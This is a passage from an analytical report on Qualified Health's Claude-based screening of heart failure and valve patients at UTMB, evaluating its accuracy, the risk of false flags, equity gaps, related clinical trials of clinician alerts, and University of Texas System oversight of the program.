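| Mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists (MRAs), such as spironolactone | Block a hormone that makes the body retain salt | High potassium, poor kidney function |
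| SGLT2 inhibitors, first developed for diabetes | Make the kidneys excrete more sugar and salt | Genital infections, dehydration |

*Clinical inertia in the treatment of heart failure*, which draws on large patient registries, gives the reasons for stopping the first three classes. Doctors add the drugs gradually and raise the doses over months, checking blood pressure and kidney function at each step. Few patients complete this process. Hodson (2026), in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care*, reported that in major registries only about 1 percent of eligible patients took target doses of at least three of the main classes.

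The screening also covers valve disease. Aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, is the most common reason for a valve procedure. According to the Mayo Clinic, it affects about 7 percent of people aged 75 and older and may cause no symptoms until it is advanced. An echocardiogram ordered for another reason may already show it. Severe cases often need a new valve, so a wrong flag can send a patient toward a procedure as well as a prescription.

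### From scattered records to a cardiologist's list

The software joins each patient's notes, laboratory results, imaging reports and procedures into a single profile. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then extracts the relevant facts, which for heart failure would include the diagnosis, the latest ejection fraction, current drugs and doses, blood pressure, kidney function, potassium, and any reason a doctor gave for leaving out a drug. The platform compares these facts with criteria taken from guidelines. Norden, Qualified Health's chief executive, said in Anthropic's sponsored interview that University of Texas physicians helped make sure the criteria matched how they wanted to treat their patients. When a cardiologist logs in, the platform shows a list of patients, with details from each chart and links to the source.

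Neither company explains whether Claude applies the criteria itself or passes the facts to ordinary code that does. Mistakes are easier to trace if code applies the criteria, because a reviewer can tell whether the model misread the chart or the rule was wrong. Atman Health, a company building a similar heart failure system with federal funding, uses a language model to interpret records and talk to patients, but a separate engine with more than 9,000 written criteria makes every clinical decision. San Diego's sepsis software also combined fixed rules with a language model.

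Qualified Health overstated its case in its January 21 release when it claimed that finding care gaps systematically across a whole population was infeasible "until now". *Missed opportunities in medical therapy for patients with heart failure* (Mukhopadhyay, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022) described an automated search of electronic records at NYU that identified heart failure patients eligible for the recommended drugs and checked what they were taking. A language model's main advantage over such a search is that it can read the notes, where doctors often record why a patient isn't on a drug.

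The criteria also need regular updating. In August 2026 the European Society of Cardiology presented a new heart failure guideline that gives its strongest recommendation to MRAs in chronic heart failure at any ejection fraction. It also raised the cutoff for a "reduced" ejection fraction to anything below 50 percent (touchCARDIO, 2026). American advice published in July still follows the 2022 guideline (HCPLive, 2026). If UTMB switched to the European rules, a patient with an ejection fraction of 45 percent could be newly counted as having a care gap, even if her health and treatment had not changed. Neither company has named the guideline behind the criteria, which makes UTMB's figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

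### A drug that looks missing

Elena, an invented patient, is 70 and has an ejection fraction of 32 percent. She takes a beta-blocker, an ACE inhibitor and an SGLT2 inhibitor, but no MRA. Two years ago her family doctor prescribed one, spironolactone. Three weeks later her potassium had risen to 6.2, well above the normal limit of about 5 and high enough to risk a dangerous heart rhythm, so the doctor stopped the drug. He explained why in a note about a phone call but didn't add it to her list of allergies and intolerances.

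Software that checked only Elena's prescriptions would flag her as undertreated. Claude could find the phone note and match it to the blood test from the same week. The platform could then take her off the list, or keep her on it and show the cardiologist the note.

Showing the note is probably better, because one high potassium result doesn't always rule out the drug permanently. Elena may have been taking potassium tablets at the time, or had an infection that temporarily affected her kidneys. A cardiologist might try a lower dose with frequent blood tests. According to *Guideline-directed medical therapy for HFrEF*, doctors vary widely in what they count as intolerance, partly because some official limits copy the rules about who could join a drug's trials. Anthropic's case study lists "further discussion" as a reason to bring a patient to a clinician's attention, and that would apply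 to Elena.

If Claude overlooks the phone note, the flag will still look well supported. The cardiologist can check the echocardiogram and the medication list and will find both accurate. Elena's latest potassium result will be normal because she no longer takes the drug that raised it. Only the phone note contains evidence against the prescription, and it won't be among the citations, so the cardiologist will have to search for it or ask Elena. In the Atman announcement, Rahul Deo, the company's chief medical officer, warned that "a single wrong adjustment can put a patient in the emergency department", and gave high potassium as an example.

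The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose the doctor had only paused spironolactone during a stomach illness and forgotten to restart it. If Claude treated the pause as a permanent reason to avoid the drug, the platform could drop Elena from the list, and she would stay on the weaker treatment.

Cases like Elena's are common. *Polypharmacy and Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy Initiation Among Adults Hospitalized With Heart Failure* looked at patients who were not taking a recommended drug when they arrived at the hospital. Of those not taking an MRA, 41 percent (201 of 490) had a contraindication, meaning a medical reason not to give the drug. The figure was 46 percent (98 of 215) for ACE inhibitors or similar drugs and 19 percent (35 of 183) for beta-blockers. A search of prescriptions alone would therefore wrongly flag many patients.

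Reading the notes doesn't always reveal why a doctor departed from the guideline. *Adherence to Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Hospitalized Older People with Heart Failure* found that side effects, postponed treatment and contraindications were common reasons, but that the records often contained no reason.

It is also hard to tell from notes whether a patient is taking a drug. In *Auditable LLM Curation of Clinical Notes Refines GLP-1 Initiation, Persistence Ascertainment* (2026), a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, physicians judged a language model right about medication status 88.2 percent of the time. If that rate applied independently to each of the four heart failure drug classes, the model would get all four right for only about 61 percent of patients. Claude may do better with heart drugs, and errors probably cluster in the same patients, but a small error rate per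 drug can still add up across four classes.

A patient's recorded ejection fraction may be out of date. Truveta's *New study reveals major gaps in follow-up care* covers more than 340,000 adults with a new record of heart failure and a reduced ejection fraction. Only 33.8 percent had another echocardiogram within a year, and heart function had improved in about 71 percent of those who did. Patients who improve should generally stay on their drugs, so an old measurement matters more for decisions about devices such as defibrillators than for decisions about drugs.

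### How Qualified Health chose and tested Claude

Qualified Health told Anthropic that it compared several models using automated tests and reviews by practicing physicians. It judged them on whether they extracted clinical facts accurately, avoided making things up, and linked each statement to its source. Norden said Claude "demonstrated the strongest performance across those dimensions" and that Anthropic's reputation for safety was another important factor.

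These are sensible criteria for Elena's case, which depends on one sentence in one note. But the company hasn't named the other models or published any scores. Physicians at UTMB also don't rely on Claude alone. VentureBeat's *Breaking the intellectual bottleneck* describes one tool at UTMB that uses GPT-4o to read clinic notes and another that uses Claude, GPT and Gemini together to assess hospital admissions. McCaffrey told VentureBeat that newer models tended to make things up less often, but still at a "non-zero" rate, so UTMB preferred tools that cite their sources.

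According to Anthropic, Qualified Health tests each deployment first on historical data, then through automated evaluations and a structured review by physicians, and finally through a release to a limited group before wider use.

The historical test could be the most informative, because the hospital already knows what happened to those patients. Testers could run the software on Elena's record as it stood two years ago and see whether it recommended the drug that later raised her potassium. They could also check whether it found patients whom doctors later recognized as undertreated. This test would still miss patients whom both the doctors and the software overlooked, so the testers would also need some charts that experts had read in full. Neither company has published the number of historical patients, the source of the correct answers, or the error rate at any stage.

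The testing period was also short. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, and the system was live by January 21. That is enough time to check how accurately the model reads charts but not enough to learn whether the patients it finds live longer or spend less time in the hospital.

Norden's assurance that clinicians review every output can only refer to the patients the software flags. If it screens a million people, it also leaves most of them off the list, and nobody could review all of those exclusions.

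### What the first month found

According to Anthropic's case study, in the first month "as many as a third" of heart failure patients had opportunities for better drug treatment, and the first round of review found "dozens" of patients whose medication could be improved. Cardiologists "could then validate" these cases and notify the care teams, but it isn't clear from that wording whether they had already confirmed the dozens of cases.

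A third would be a low figure if the software counted every departure from the guideline, because most heart failure patients would then have a gap in treatment. In the study of older patients, 15 percent left the hospital on all four drug classes, and only 3 percent took the best dose of all four. CRTonline reports that fewer than a quarter of veterans with a reduced ejection fraction receive all four promptly after diagnosis.

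The software's figure of one third may be low because it leaves out patients with a good reason not to take a drug. In *A machine learning evaluation of patient characteristics associated with prescribing*, 60 percent of 3,832 patients had no prescription for an MRA. If 41 percent of those had a contraindication, as in the hospital study, about 35 percent of all patients could take an MRA but had no prescription. That is close to UTMB's figure, but for only one class of drug. Alternatively, UTMB's doctors may prescribe better than most, the criteria may be narrow, or the software may miss many patients. The published result doesn't include the number of heart failure patients or define "opportunity", so it can't be used to choose between these explanations.

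Anthropic's case study also gives inconsistent figures for the number of people being screened, with more than one million at UTMB in one place and two million in another. The larger number probably refers to the whole UT System. Since UTMB was the only live site in January, one million is the better figure for the screening that produced these results.

The first results are small even against a total of one million patients. If 1 to 3 percent of those patients have heart failure, a third of that group would be roughly 3,300 to 10,000 people, compared with the dozens in the first review. A cautious start would explain the difference, and a controlled rollout should start cautiously. But in that case, the January results offer signs of a practical benefit for only dozens of patients.

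The January 21 release reports a "high level of agreement" but gives no percentage, and it isn't clear what the clinicians agreed with. A cardiologist could agree that Elena isn't taking an MRA, that the guideline recommends one, or that she should start one. Such judgments can differ widely. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a language model's recommendations in 20 cases. They found 95 percent consistent with the guidelines but agreed with only 65 percent, and in six cases the model had left out clinically important information.

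### False flags and missed patients

A screening test can be right about most people and still be wrong about most of those it flags. UTMB's real numbers aren't public, so the ones in this example are made up. Suppose that 10,000 of one million people (1 percent) need a change in treatment. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning it flags 90 percent of those people, and a specificity of 98 percent, meaning it correctly leaves out 98 percent of the others.

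| | Needs a change | Doesn't need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 31 percent of the flags are correct. At five minutes each, reviewing all 28,800 would take 2,400 hours, more than a full working year for one cardiologist. Of those hours, 1,650 would go to patients who need no change. For 90 percent of the flags to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only 1,000 people, which requires a specificity of about 99.9 percent.

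The software's flags can be much more accurate if it first narrows the search to people with heart failure. Suppose there are 18,000 of them and 6,000 need a change in treatment. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the software flags 5,400 correctly and 240 wrongly, so about 96 percent of its flags are right. UTMB's clinicians could have found high agreement this way even if the system was far from perfect. But identifying the 18,000 is also a screening task, and any patient the software misses at that stage drops out.

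High agreement is also almost no evidence of how many patients the software misses. If a more cautious version correctly flagged only 2,700 of the 6,000 and wrongly flagged 120 others, about 96 percent of its flags would still be right. The cardiologists reviewing the list would see no difference, but the software would miss 3,300 patients instead of 600.

To tell the two versions apart, someone has to read the charts of patients who were not flagged. In a random sample of 300 from the heart failure group, a reviewer would expect about 15 missed patients with the first version and 65 with the second. Reading those charts would take one person a few weeks. Sampling from the whole million would be much less efficient, since only about one in 970 unflagged people in the first example needs a change.

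UTMB already does this kind of check on another tool, which looks for calcium in the heart's arteries on CT scans. According to VentureBeat, radiologists regularly score a random selection of scans without seeing the software's score. Because the selection isn't limited to high scores, it can reveal disease that the software missed. McCaffrey also said that UTMB measures its models' sensitivity and specificity before and after deployment. If it does so for the Claude system, publishing the results could answer the main open question about accuracy.

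### The estimate of 4 to 6 million overlooked Texans

According to Anthropic's case study, an estimated 4 to 6 million Texans a year qualify for "evidence-based interventions" but are never identified. Qualified Health's release gives the same range and adds that tens of millions of Americans are in this position. Neither document gives a source or method for these estimates, or lists the treatments counted.

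The range of 4 to 6 million is between an eighth and a fifth of the Texas population. Heart failure can account for only a small part of it. About 7.7 million Americans have the condition, according to Hodson, and Texas, with about 9 percent of the country's population, would have roughly 700,000 of them. The rest would have to have other conditions, and preventive care for high blood pressure or cholesterol could easily add millions. But then most of the 4 to 6 million would not be candidates for the procedures and life-saving treatments that the companies emphasize.

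The Texas figure may simply be the state's share of a national estimate. If that share is nine percent, about 4 to 6 million people in Texas would correspond to 45 to 67 million nationally, which fits "tens of millions of Americans". This is a guess, and even if it is right, the source of the national number would still be unknown. It is also unclear whether the estimate counts someone who goes untreated for three years once or three times. Until the companies publish their method, the estimate is of little use for judging how many people the UTMB system could help.

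### Underserved patients and unequal records

One of the project's two stated goals is to expand access to treatment, "particularly for underserved populations". Inova's *New study shows AI alerts help more heart patients get life-saving valve* (2026) describes a trial of valve-disease alerts at 35 hospitals. Cardiovascular Business' *AI-powered EHR alerts make a world of difference for cardiologists, heart patients* quotes the researchers' finding that women, older adults, racial and ethnic minorities, poorer patients and rural residents are less likely to receive valve treatment, even after accounting for how sick they are. Screening could help because software that applies the same criteria to every record could find people whose doctors never thought to refer them.

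The screening can only find people who have a record. Texas 2036 (2023), a policy group, counted 4.9 million uninsured people in the state. Many of them rarely see doctors, so they may never have had the echocardiogram that would reveal a weak heart or a narrow valve. Even patients who do visit a hospital can have gaps in their data. In *On Using Large Language Models to Enhance Clinically-Driven Missing Data Recovery Algorithms* (2025), the records of 1,000 patients lacked, on average, four of the measurements needed for a general health index.

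Poorer patients may also get their care outside UTMB. AJMC's *GDMT Underused for Heart Failure in Underserved FQHC Population* reports on a community clinic for mostly low-income, uninsured people. Among the clinic's heart failure patients with an ejection fraction below 50 percent, 93 percent had a beta-blocker, but only 29 percent had an MRA and 34 percent an SGLT2 inhibitor. A search of UTMB's records would miss such gaps at any clinic that doesn't share its data with the hospital.

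The screening could widen the difference between groups. Patients with good insurance and frequent visits have fuller records, so Claude can more easily show that they meet the criteria. If they fill most of the list, they will also take most of the cardiologists' time. To check for this, UTMB could compare the share of patients flagged, and the share missed in a random sample, by insurance status and home county.

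Being on the list doesn't guarantee treatment either. Someone has to call the patient, arrange blood tests and follow up as the doses rise. The project's justification is that Texas has too few clinicians, but the software gives them more patients to see. According to Hodson, 1,454 of the 3,143 counties in the US have no practicing cardiologist. For a patient in one of those counties, a change that her family doctor can make is much more useful than a referral to Galveston. The extra work is worthwhile if most flags are correct, but a long list of doubtful ones would take time from patients whose needs are already known. It would also encourage the quick approvals that lead to automation bias.

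For valve disease, the main risk is an unnecessary procedure. A patient with a narrow valve but no symptoms may do well with regular scans, and replacing the valve carries a risk of stroke or death. Qualified Health's software provides a real safeguard by showing cardiologists "appropriateness criteria", which set out when a procedure is justified. But hospitals usually earn more from procedures than from prescriptions, and Qualified Health invites hospitals on its homepage to turn AI into "sustained margin growth". Neither company has published how many valve patients the software flagged or how many of them had a procedure.

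### Results since January

The January 21 release claimed the system had already "accelerated" care for eligible patients. In the later sponsored interview with Anthropic, Norden went further and said doctors can contact patients directly, bring them in, change their medications and, in some cases, "find and perform life-saving procedures". He gave no numbers for any of these.

In March 2026, Qualified Health said its work at UTMB had generated more than $15 million in "measurable run-rate impact" within six months. A run rate projects a recent pace over a full year, so the hospital had not necessarily saved or earned that much already. The figure also covers the company's work across UTMB, including staff tools unrelated to heart disease. The announcements and articles on Qualified Health's *Insights* page include no study of what happened to the heart patients.

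UTMB's published success stories come from the CT tool, which doesn't use Claude. In February, UTMB (2026) described a patient whose severe artery disease was discovered through software that reads ordinary CT scans. In July, UTMB (2026) posted a sponsored story about David Hirsch, a policeman who received an unexpected letter after software found signs of heart disease on scans of his lungs. He had a blockage in a major artery and underwent a successful procedure to treat it. According to the July story, the heart institute is also using AI to review medical records. This may refer to the Claude system, but the story includes no patients found that way.

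Qualified Health advertises that it continuously tracks the clinical impact of every product it deploys, so it should be able to report more than this. The most useful numbers would be how many patients the software flagged, how many of those a cardiologist confirmed, how many started a drug or increased its dose, and how many were still taking it months later. The company should also count harms. Researchers plan to track high potassium, low blood pressure and slow heart rhythms that the drugs may have caused in a registered trial of similar messages to doctors, which Veeva lists as *Large Language Model-Generated Messages to Improve Guideline-Directed Medical Therapy in Heart Failure*.

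## Trials of prompting clinicians to improve heart-failure treatment

A correct flag helps a patient only if several people act on it. Suppose UTMB's software flags Elena, the invented patient who once stopped spironolactone because of high potassium. A cardiologist has to open the list, read her entry and agree that a second try is worth the risk. Someone has to contact her and prescribe the drug. She has to collect it, take it every day and come in for blood tests. If her potassium stays normal, the doctor can raise the dose. Any benefit, such as avoiding a hospital stay, comes over the following months and years.

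Small losses at each step add up. If four out of five patients got through each of five steps, only about a third would reach the end. Losses at a single step can be much larger. *Improving implementation of evidence‐based therapies for heart failure* describes a program that found 1,131 candidates for help with their heart failure drugs in a hospital's records. Their physicians excluded 831 of them, and 218 of the rest agreed to take part.

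Doctors improve some patients' treatment without prompting, so counting new prescriptions after a flag overstates the flag's effect. Several teams have run randomized trials to account for this.

### PROMPT-HF and the alert at the moment of ordering

Researchers at Yale presented the PROMPT-HF trial in April 2022. According to the American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF* (2022), they enrolled 100 clinicians who saw many patients with heart failure and a reduced ejection fraction, and randomly chose half to receive an alert. The alert appeared while the clinician was entering orders for a visit and listed the patient's current drugs and doses beside the recommended ones. The clinician could then prescribe any that were missing.

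The clinicians saw 1,310 patients over about seven months. Within 30 days, 25.7 percent of patients in the alert group had a prescription for an additional class of drug, compared with 18.7 percent in the other group. That is about one extra patient with such a prescription for every 14 in the alert group. *Interventions to improve adherence to clinical practice guidelines when treating cardiovascular disease* gives an adjusted relative risk of 1.41, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.03 to 1.93. The difference was larger, at 36.2 percent compared with 26.2 percent, when the count also included higher doses of existing drugs.

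Patient Care Online's *PROMPT-HF* reports that 48 percent of clinicians who saw the alert said they would deal with its recommendation later, while 25 percent accepted it.

The same article reports no significant difference in emergency visits or hospitalizations at 30 days. HCPLive's *PROMPT-HF* lists death as another secondary outcome, but the trial was too small and too short to show whether the alert saved lives or kept people out of the hospital.

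Suppose 20 of every 100 patients would be hospitalized within a year, and an added drug lowers a patient's risk to 15 percent. The alert got a new drug class to 7 more patients in every 100, so it would prevent 0.35 hospitalizations per 100 patients. By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 200,000 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

Tariq Ahmad, who led PROMPT-HF, said he had "no question" that wider use would dramatically improve survival. The drugs save lives, so some benefit is likely, but 7 extra prescriptions per 100 patients is a modest increase. Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2022) reported that AstraZeneca, which sells an SGLT2 inhibitor, funded the trial, and that Yale was running a wider campaign to improve heart failure prescribing at the time. The campaign may have raised prescribing in the comparison group and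 made the alert look less effective than it would be elsewhere.

### BETTER CARE-HF and the monthly list

Another trial, BETTER CARE-HF, is more relevant to Texas because UTMB's cardiologists get a list of patients. *Building Electronic Tools To Enhance and Reinforce CArdiovascular REcommendations for Heart Failure* (Mukhopadhyay, 2025) describes how a team at NYU compared two ways of telling cardiologists about patients who could take an MRA but had no prescription for one.

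The team randomly divided 180 cardiologists into three equal groups. One group saw an alert at the top of the patient's chart during a visit, with the relevant test results and a prepared order. Another got a monthly inbox message listing eligible patients, which Healio (2023) reported were those the cardiologist had seen in the past two months or would see in the next one. The third group got neither. Over six months, the cardiologists saw 2,211 eligible patients, and the researchers counted how many received a new MRA prescription.

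| | Alert during the visit | Monthly list | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cardiologists | 29.6% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
| Busiest third | 31.2% | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Other cardiologists | 28.2% | 19.6% | 14.8% |

The alert led to one additional prescription for every 5.6 patients, and the list led to one for every 25.6. The list probably helped, but the confidence interval for its relative effect runs from 1.04 to 2.21, so the gain could be very small. About three quarters of the patients who received a prescription in the list group would probably have received one anyway, since the rate without a prompt was 11.7 percent.

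Doctors see an alert while the patient is in the room, when they can discuss the drug and order blood tests, but a list arrives while they are doing something else. In interviews before the trial, one cardiologist admitted ignoring an early version of the list because "there were so many patients on the list". Another wanted it to include the date of each patient's next visit and wasn't going to look it up. The team revised both tools after these interviews, but the list still had much less effect than the alert.

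The alert's advantage over no prompt was greatest among the busiest cardiologists, who prescribed the fewest MRAs without a prompt. This matters for a project meant to ease a clinician shortage.

The NYU team used fixed rules to select patients, excluding anyone with very low blood pressure, a latest potassium result above 5.0, poor kidney function or a recorded intolerance to the drug. Those rules would have selected Elena, whose earlier problem appears only in a phone note. Even if Claude found that note, the doctor could still get the more accurate list at the wrong time.

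The researchers did not track whether patients filled their prescriptions or took the drug, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Prescribing of Key Heart Failure Medications Improved with Tailored Digital Alerts* (2023). Mukhopadhyay estimates that the alert could save more than 3,500 lives a year if it had the same effect across the country, but this is a projection from prescriptions because the trial didn't measure deaths.

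The alert may have increased MRA prescribing less among Black patients than among White patients, which matters for the Texas project's aim of helping underserved patients. It made a prescription about 3.5 times as likely among White patients and 1.6 times as likely among Black patients. Only 191 patients were Black, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so a larger trial should check whether it was due to chance.

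Alerts to clinicians don't always improve treatment. *Digital and algorithmic strategies for guideline-directed medical therapy initiation and up-titration* (Gautam, GC and colleagues, 2026) reviews six randomized trials, including PROMPT-AHF, which tested alerts for 1,012 patients hospitalized with acute heart failure. By discharge, 34 percent of patients in each group had an additional class of drug.

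### Programs that adjust the drugs

Some programs do more than notify a doctor. They collect readings from patients at home and use them to adjust treatment every week or two, so someone is responsible for the later steps as well as the first prescription.

The AIM-POWER trial, reported in *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy* (DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues, 2026), tested such a program on 122 patients at 21 US sites. Patients weighed themselves daily and measured their blood pressure and heart rate twice a day. Every two weeks, software turned the readings into dosing recommendations for the clinicians. After 90 days, patients in the program had gained an average of 1.72 points on an eight-point score of drug treatment, compared with 0.44 points under usual care. The abstract does not name a funder or report hospitalizations or deaths.

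DeVore also led VITAL-HF, a six-month trial with 178 patients at seven sites. He presented it in September 2025, and *Remote digital intervention targeting heart failure medical therapy* (DeVore, Green and colleagues, 2026) appeared in June. Patients in both groups received a connected blood pressure cuff and scale. In the program group, clinicians also received treatment recommendations, and health coaches helped patients with practical matters such as lab tests and pharmacies.

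The program group gained 2.0 points on a 12-point treatment score, and the usual-care group gained 1.4. The adjusted difference was 0.78 points, with a confidence interval of 0.21 to 1.34. The program group had four possible safety events and the usual-care group had seven. Duke Health's *Remote Health Care Helps Heart Failure Patients Get the Right Medications Faster* also reports no increase in hospitalizations or emergency visits, but with 178 patients, a rare harm could easily go undetected.

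The paper lists Story Health as the funder, while Duke Health names Innovaccer, the company behind the Story Health platform. Innovaccer's *VITAL-HF Trial Demonstrates Remote Digital Intervention Safely Improves Guideline-Directed Therapy* (2025) highlights that 44 percent of the program's patients were taking all four drug classes at six months, "versus markedly fewer at baseline". The fairer comparison is with the usual-care group at six months, because those patients improved too.

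All four remote programs in the review by Gautam and colleagues, which covers AIM-POWER but not VITAL-HF, improved treatment. One of them, Hózhó, used ordinary phone calls and home blood pressure cuffs with 103 American Indian patients in rural areas. Patients filled a prescription for an additional drug class within 30 days in 66.2 percent of the periods when they were in the program, compared with 13.1 percent of the usual-care periods. Patients who fill a prescription are closer to benefiting from it than those who only receive one. The result is also encouraging for patients who live far from a cardiologist or have no smartphone, which VITAL-HF required.

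Doctors and patients knew who was in the program, which weakens all of these results. A doctor who knows that researchers are counting prescriptions may treat those patients more actively. The programs also take a lot of staff time, and none of the six trials in the review included a formal cost analysis.

Intensive follow-up by people has better evidence of a health benefit. Gautam and colleagues cite STRONG-HF, in which frequent visits and rapid dose increases after a hospital stay improved patients' outcomes. EMJ's *Nurse Care Improves Heart Failure Outcomes* (2026) reports that a program of early treatment and continued follow-up by nurses reduced deaths by 22 percent over two years. By contrast, CONNECT-HF, a large quality-improvement program, had little effect on drug treatment and did not reduce deaths or repeat hospital stays.

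### ASSIST-HF, a pilot with a language model

*Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes ASSIST-HF, a trial of 60 patients newly diagnosed at one English hospital with heart failure and a reduced ejection fraction. Every two weeks, staff with no medical training asked half of the patients scripted questions and entered the answers and blood results into a system built on GPT-4. The system searched heart failure guidelines and recommended drug changes. A cardiologist reviewed each recommendation remotely and wrote any prescriptions. The other patients saw doctors or nurses as usual.

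After 12 weeks, patients in the AI group had better drug treatment, lower levels of a blood marker of heart strain, and fewer hospitalizations. The cardiologists did not disagree with the system over safety.

The hospitalization result is promising but weak. Each group had only 30 patients, and the researchers treated their statistical tests as exploratory. The AI group also had a guaranteed review every two weeks, while visits in the other group depended on need and available appointments. The extra visits alone could explain the improvement. A later trial could separate the effect of the language model from that of the visits by giving everyone a visit every two weeks and using the model for only half of them.

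For UTMB, the pilot is mainly evidence about what could happen after Claude flags a patient. Nurses, pharmacists or trained assistants could follow up, with a cardiologist approving each treatment change.

### The trial at Mass General Brigham

The closest known test of the Texas idea is a trial (NCT07337577) at Mass General Brigham, the Boston health system that also invested in Carta. A language model reads a heart failure patient's test results, prescriptions and notes, then writes a short message to the cardiology clinician in the week before a scheduled visit. The message suggests drugs to start or increase and points out risks such as high potassium or an earlier intolerance. According to the Veeva entry, the system runs on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, and can't place orders or contact patients.

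The trial is cluster-randomized, as PROMPT-HF and BETTER CARE-HF were. The researchers randomly assign clinicians or clinics to receive messages or not, and each patient is in the same group as their clinician. If they randomized individual patients instead, a cardiologist who read a message about one patient might remember to check the next patient's drugs too. That would improve care in the comparison group and hide part of the messages' effect.

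The disadvantage is that patients of the same doctor tend to get similar treatment, so each additional patient provides less new information. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one doctor's patients are. With 25 doctors, 20 patients each and an ICC of 0.05, 500 patients provide about as much information as 256 independent ones. With 100 patients per doctor, 2,500 patients provide only about as much information as 420 independent ones.

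The registry entry gives two patient totals, "up to 2,500" in the description and 500 in the enrollment field. If the higher total only means more patients per clinician, the extra patients add much less than their number suggests. The entry doesn't give the number of clinicians.

The main outcome is whether the patient starts a new class of drug or gets a higher dose of an existing one within 30 days of the visit. The researchers will also measure how often the system delivers its messages and ask clinicians what they think of them in an optional survey. A combined safety measure covers hospitalizations and emergency visits for heart failure, kidney injury, high potassium, and dangerously low blood pressure or slow heart rhythms. Better treatment should reduce hospitalizations for heart failure but could raise potassium in some patients, and these effects could cancel out in the combined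 measure.

The trial had not started recruiting when its sponsor last updated the record in April 2026, according to Syfrah (2026). The sponsor planned to start the trial in June 2026, hold the last visit for the main outcome in July 2027, and finish in December 2027. Results are therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

Even if the Boston trial clearly succeeded, its results would apply only partly to UTMB. Each message concerns one patient and is sent shortly before a visit, so the messages resemble the NYU alert more than a list. The trial covers patients who have already been to a cardiology clinic, and it excludes those with severe valve disease, whom UTMB also wants to find. Because it compares the messages with usual care, it won't show whether a language model does better than the simpler rules that NYU used.

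### What to expect from UTMB's list, and how to test it

The NYU results suggest that a list alone would get new prescriptions to about 4 more patients in every 100 over six months, and an alert during visits to about 18 more. UTMB's early figures imply that very roughly 3,300 to 10,000 heart failure patients could be treated better. At the NYU rates, a list would lead to about 130 to 390 extra prescriptions, and an alert to about 590 to 1,790. These estimates are loose because the NYU trial covered one class of drug in patients who were already seeing a cardiologist.

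UTMB's list could work better than NYU's. Claude may leave out more of the patients who can't take a drug, and Norden has said that doctors can contact the patients on the list and bring them in. If staff do that for everyone listed, the system would resemble a follow-up program. But patients without an upcoming appointment may be harder to reach than those in the NYU trial.

UTMB could find out by randomizing clinics to three groups. The software would screen patients in all three, but clinicians in the first group would not see the results during the trial. The second group would get the list as it is now. The third would get the list plus a nurse or pharmacist who calls patients, arranges blood tests and raises doses under a cardiologist's supervision. If UTMB doesn't want to withhold the list for long, it could instead give the list to one clinic after another in random order and compare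 clinics before and after they receive it.

The researchers should count outcomes for every heart failure patient in each clinic, including those whom Claude didn't flag. The main outcome could be whether patients have filled prescriptions for more of the recommended drugs, or for higher doses, after six months. To detect a gain as small as the NYU list's, they would need about 1,200 patients with a treatment gap in each group, and more to allow for clustering. UTMB probably has enough patients for that, but far too few to show whether a list reduces hospitalizations. The researchers should still record hospitalizations, along with high potassium, kidney injury and low blood pressure.

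This design would test the service as a whole but wouldn't measure Claude's contribution. To measure that, UTMB could give some clinics a list from a rule-based search like NYU's and others a list from Claude, with the same follow-up for both. If Claude's reading of the notes is as useful as Qualified Health believes, the clinics using Claude's list should treat more patients properly and spend less time on patients flagged by mistake.

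Valve disease needs a separate trial with different outcomes. *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Automated Notifications for the Identification and Treatment* describes a design that randomizes clinicians to receive notices about patients with serious valve disease, then counts valve procedures and visits to a specialist heart team over 90 days. A procedure shows that someone acted on the notice, but the patient benefits only if she needed the procedure, so UTMB would also have to track complications and survival.

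## The wider University of Texas rollout and the rules it falls under

UTMB is the only University of Texas institution where Qualified Health and Anthropic have reported a working heart screening, though the announcements sounded broader. In the January 21 release, Qualified Health described a deployment "across the University of Texas System" and mentioned further down that UTMB was the first site. So far, the other institutions have mostly received a general-purpose chat tool that draws on several AI models.

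### Eight institutions and one program

The University of Texas System has eight health institutions, which Qualified Health listed as partners in March 2026. They are UTMB in Galveston, UT Health San Antonio, MD Anderson Cancer Center and UTHealth Houston (both in Houston), UT Southwestern in Dallas, UT Health Tyler, UT Rio Grande Valley, and Dell Medical School in Austin. In October 2026, UT Austin combined the medical school with its clinics and a planned hospital under the name UT Dell Medicine, according to Landi (2026) in *UT Austin unveils UT Dell Medicine as it bets big*.

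The system launched UT REAL Health AI in November 2025 to coordinate AI across these institutions. Kazmi is its executive sponsor, McCaffrey its chair, and Nyma Shah of MD Anderson its executive director. UT System's *R.E.A.L. Health AI* also lists a nine-member steering committee, drawn from the system's offices and six of the eight institutions. It has no members from Tyler or Rio Grande Valley, which serve rural East Texas and the Mexican border. This gap is odd because the program's heart project aims to reach underserved patients.

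Four workgroups do the practical work. One chooses and runs pilot projects, one trains staff, and one measures how ready each institution is for AI. The fourth, model management, matters most for the heart screening because UT System expects it to produce validation reports and monitor models after launch. A validation report on the Claude screening could answer many of the questions that the companies' announcements leave open, but UT System hasn't promised to publish one. UT System's *Workgroups* lists McCaffrey, who runs AI at UTMB, as a member of the model management workgroup, so a report would be more credible if people from another institution wrote it.

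The legislature provided $15 million of the program's $25 million, although UT System attributed the $25 million to a legislative request. UT System Board of Regents' *Health Affairs Committee* (2026) shows that the regents had already approved the other $10 million in February 2025 from the Available University Fund, which holds income from the state's university endowment. In May 2026 the regents had a proposal before them for another $15 million to support the program through fiscal year 2028. UTMB, which hosts the program's best-known project, is also its fiscal agent and handles money for it.

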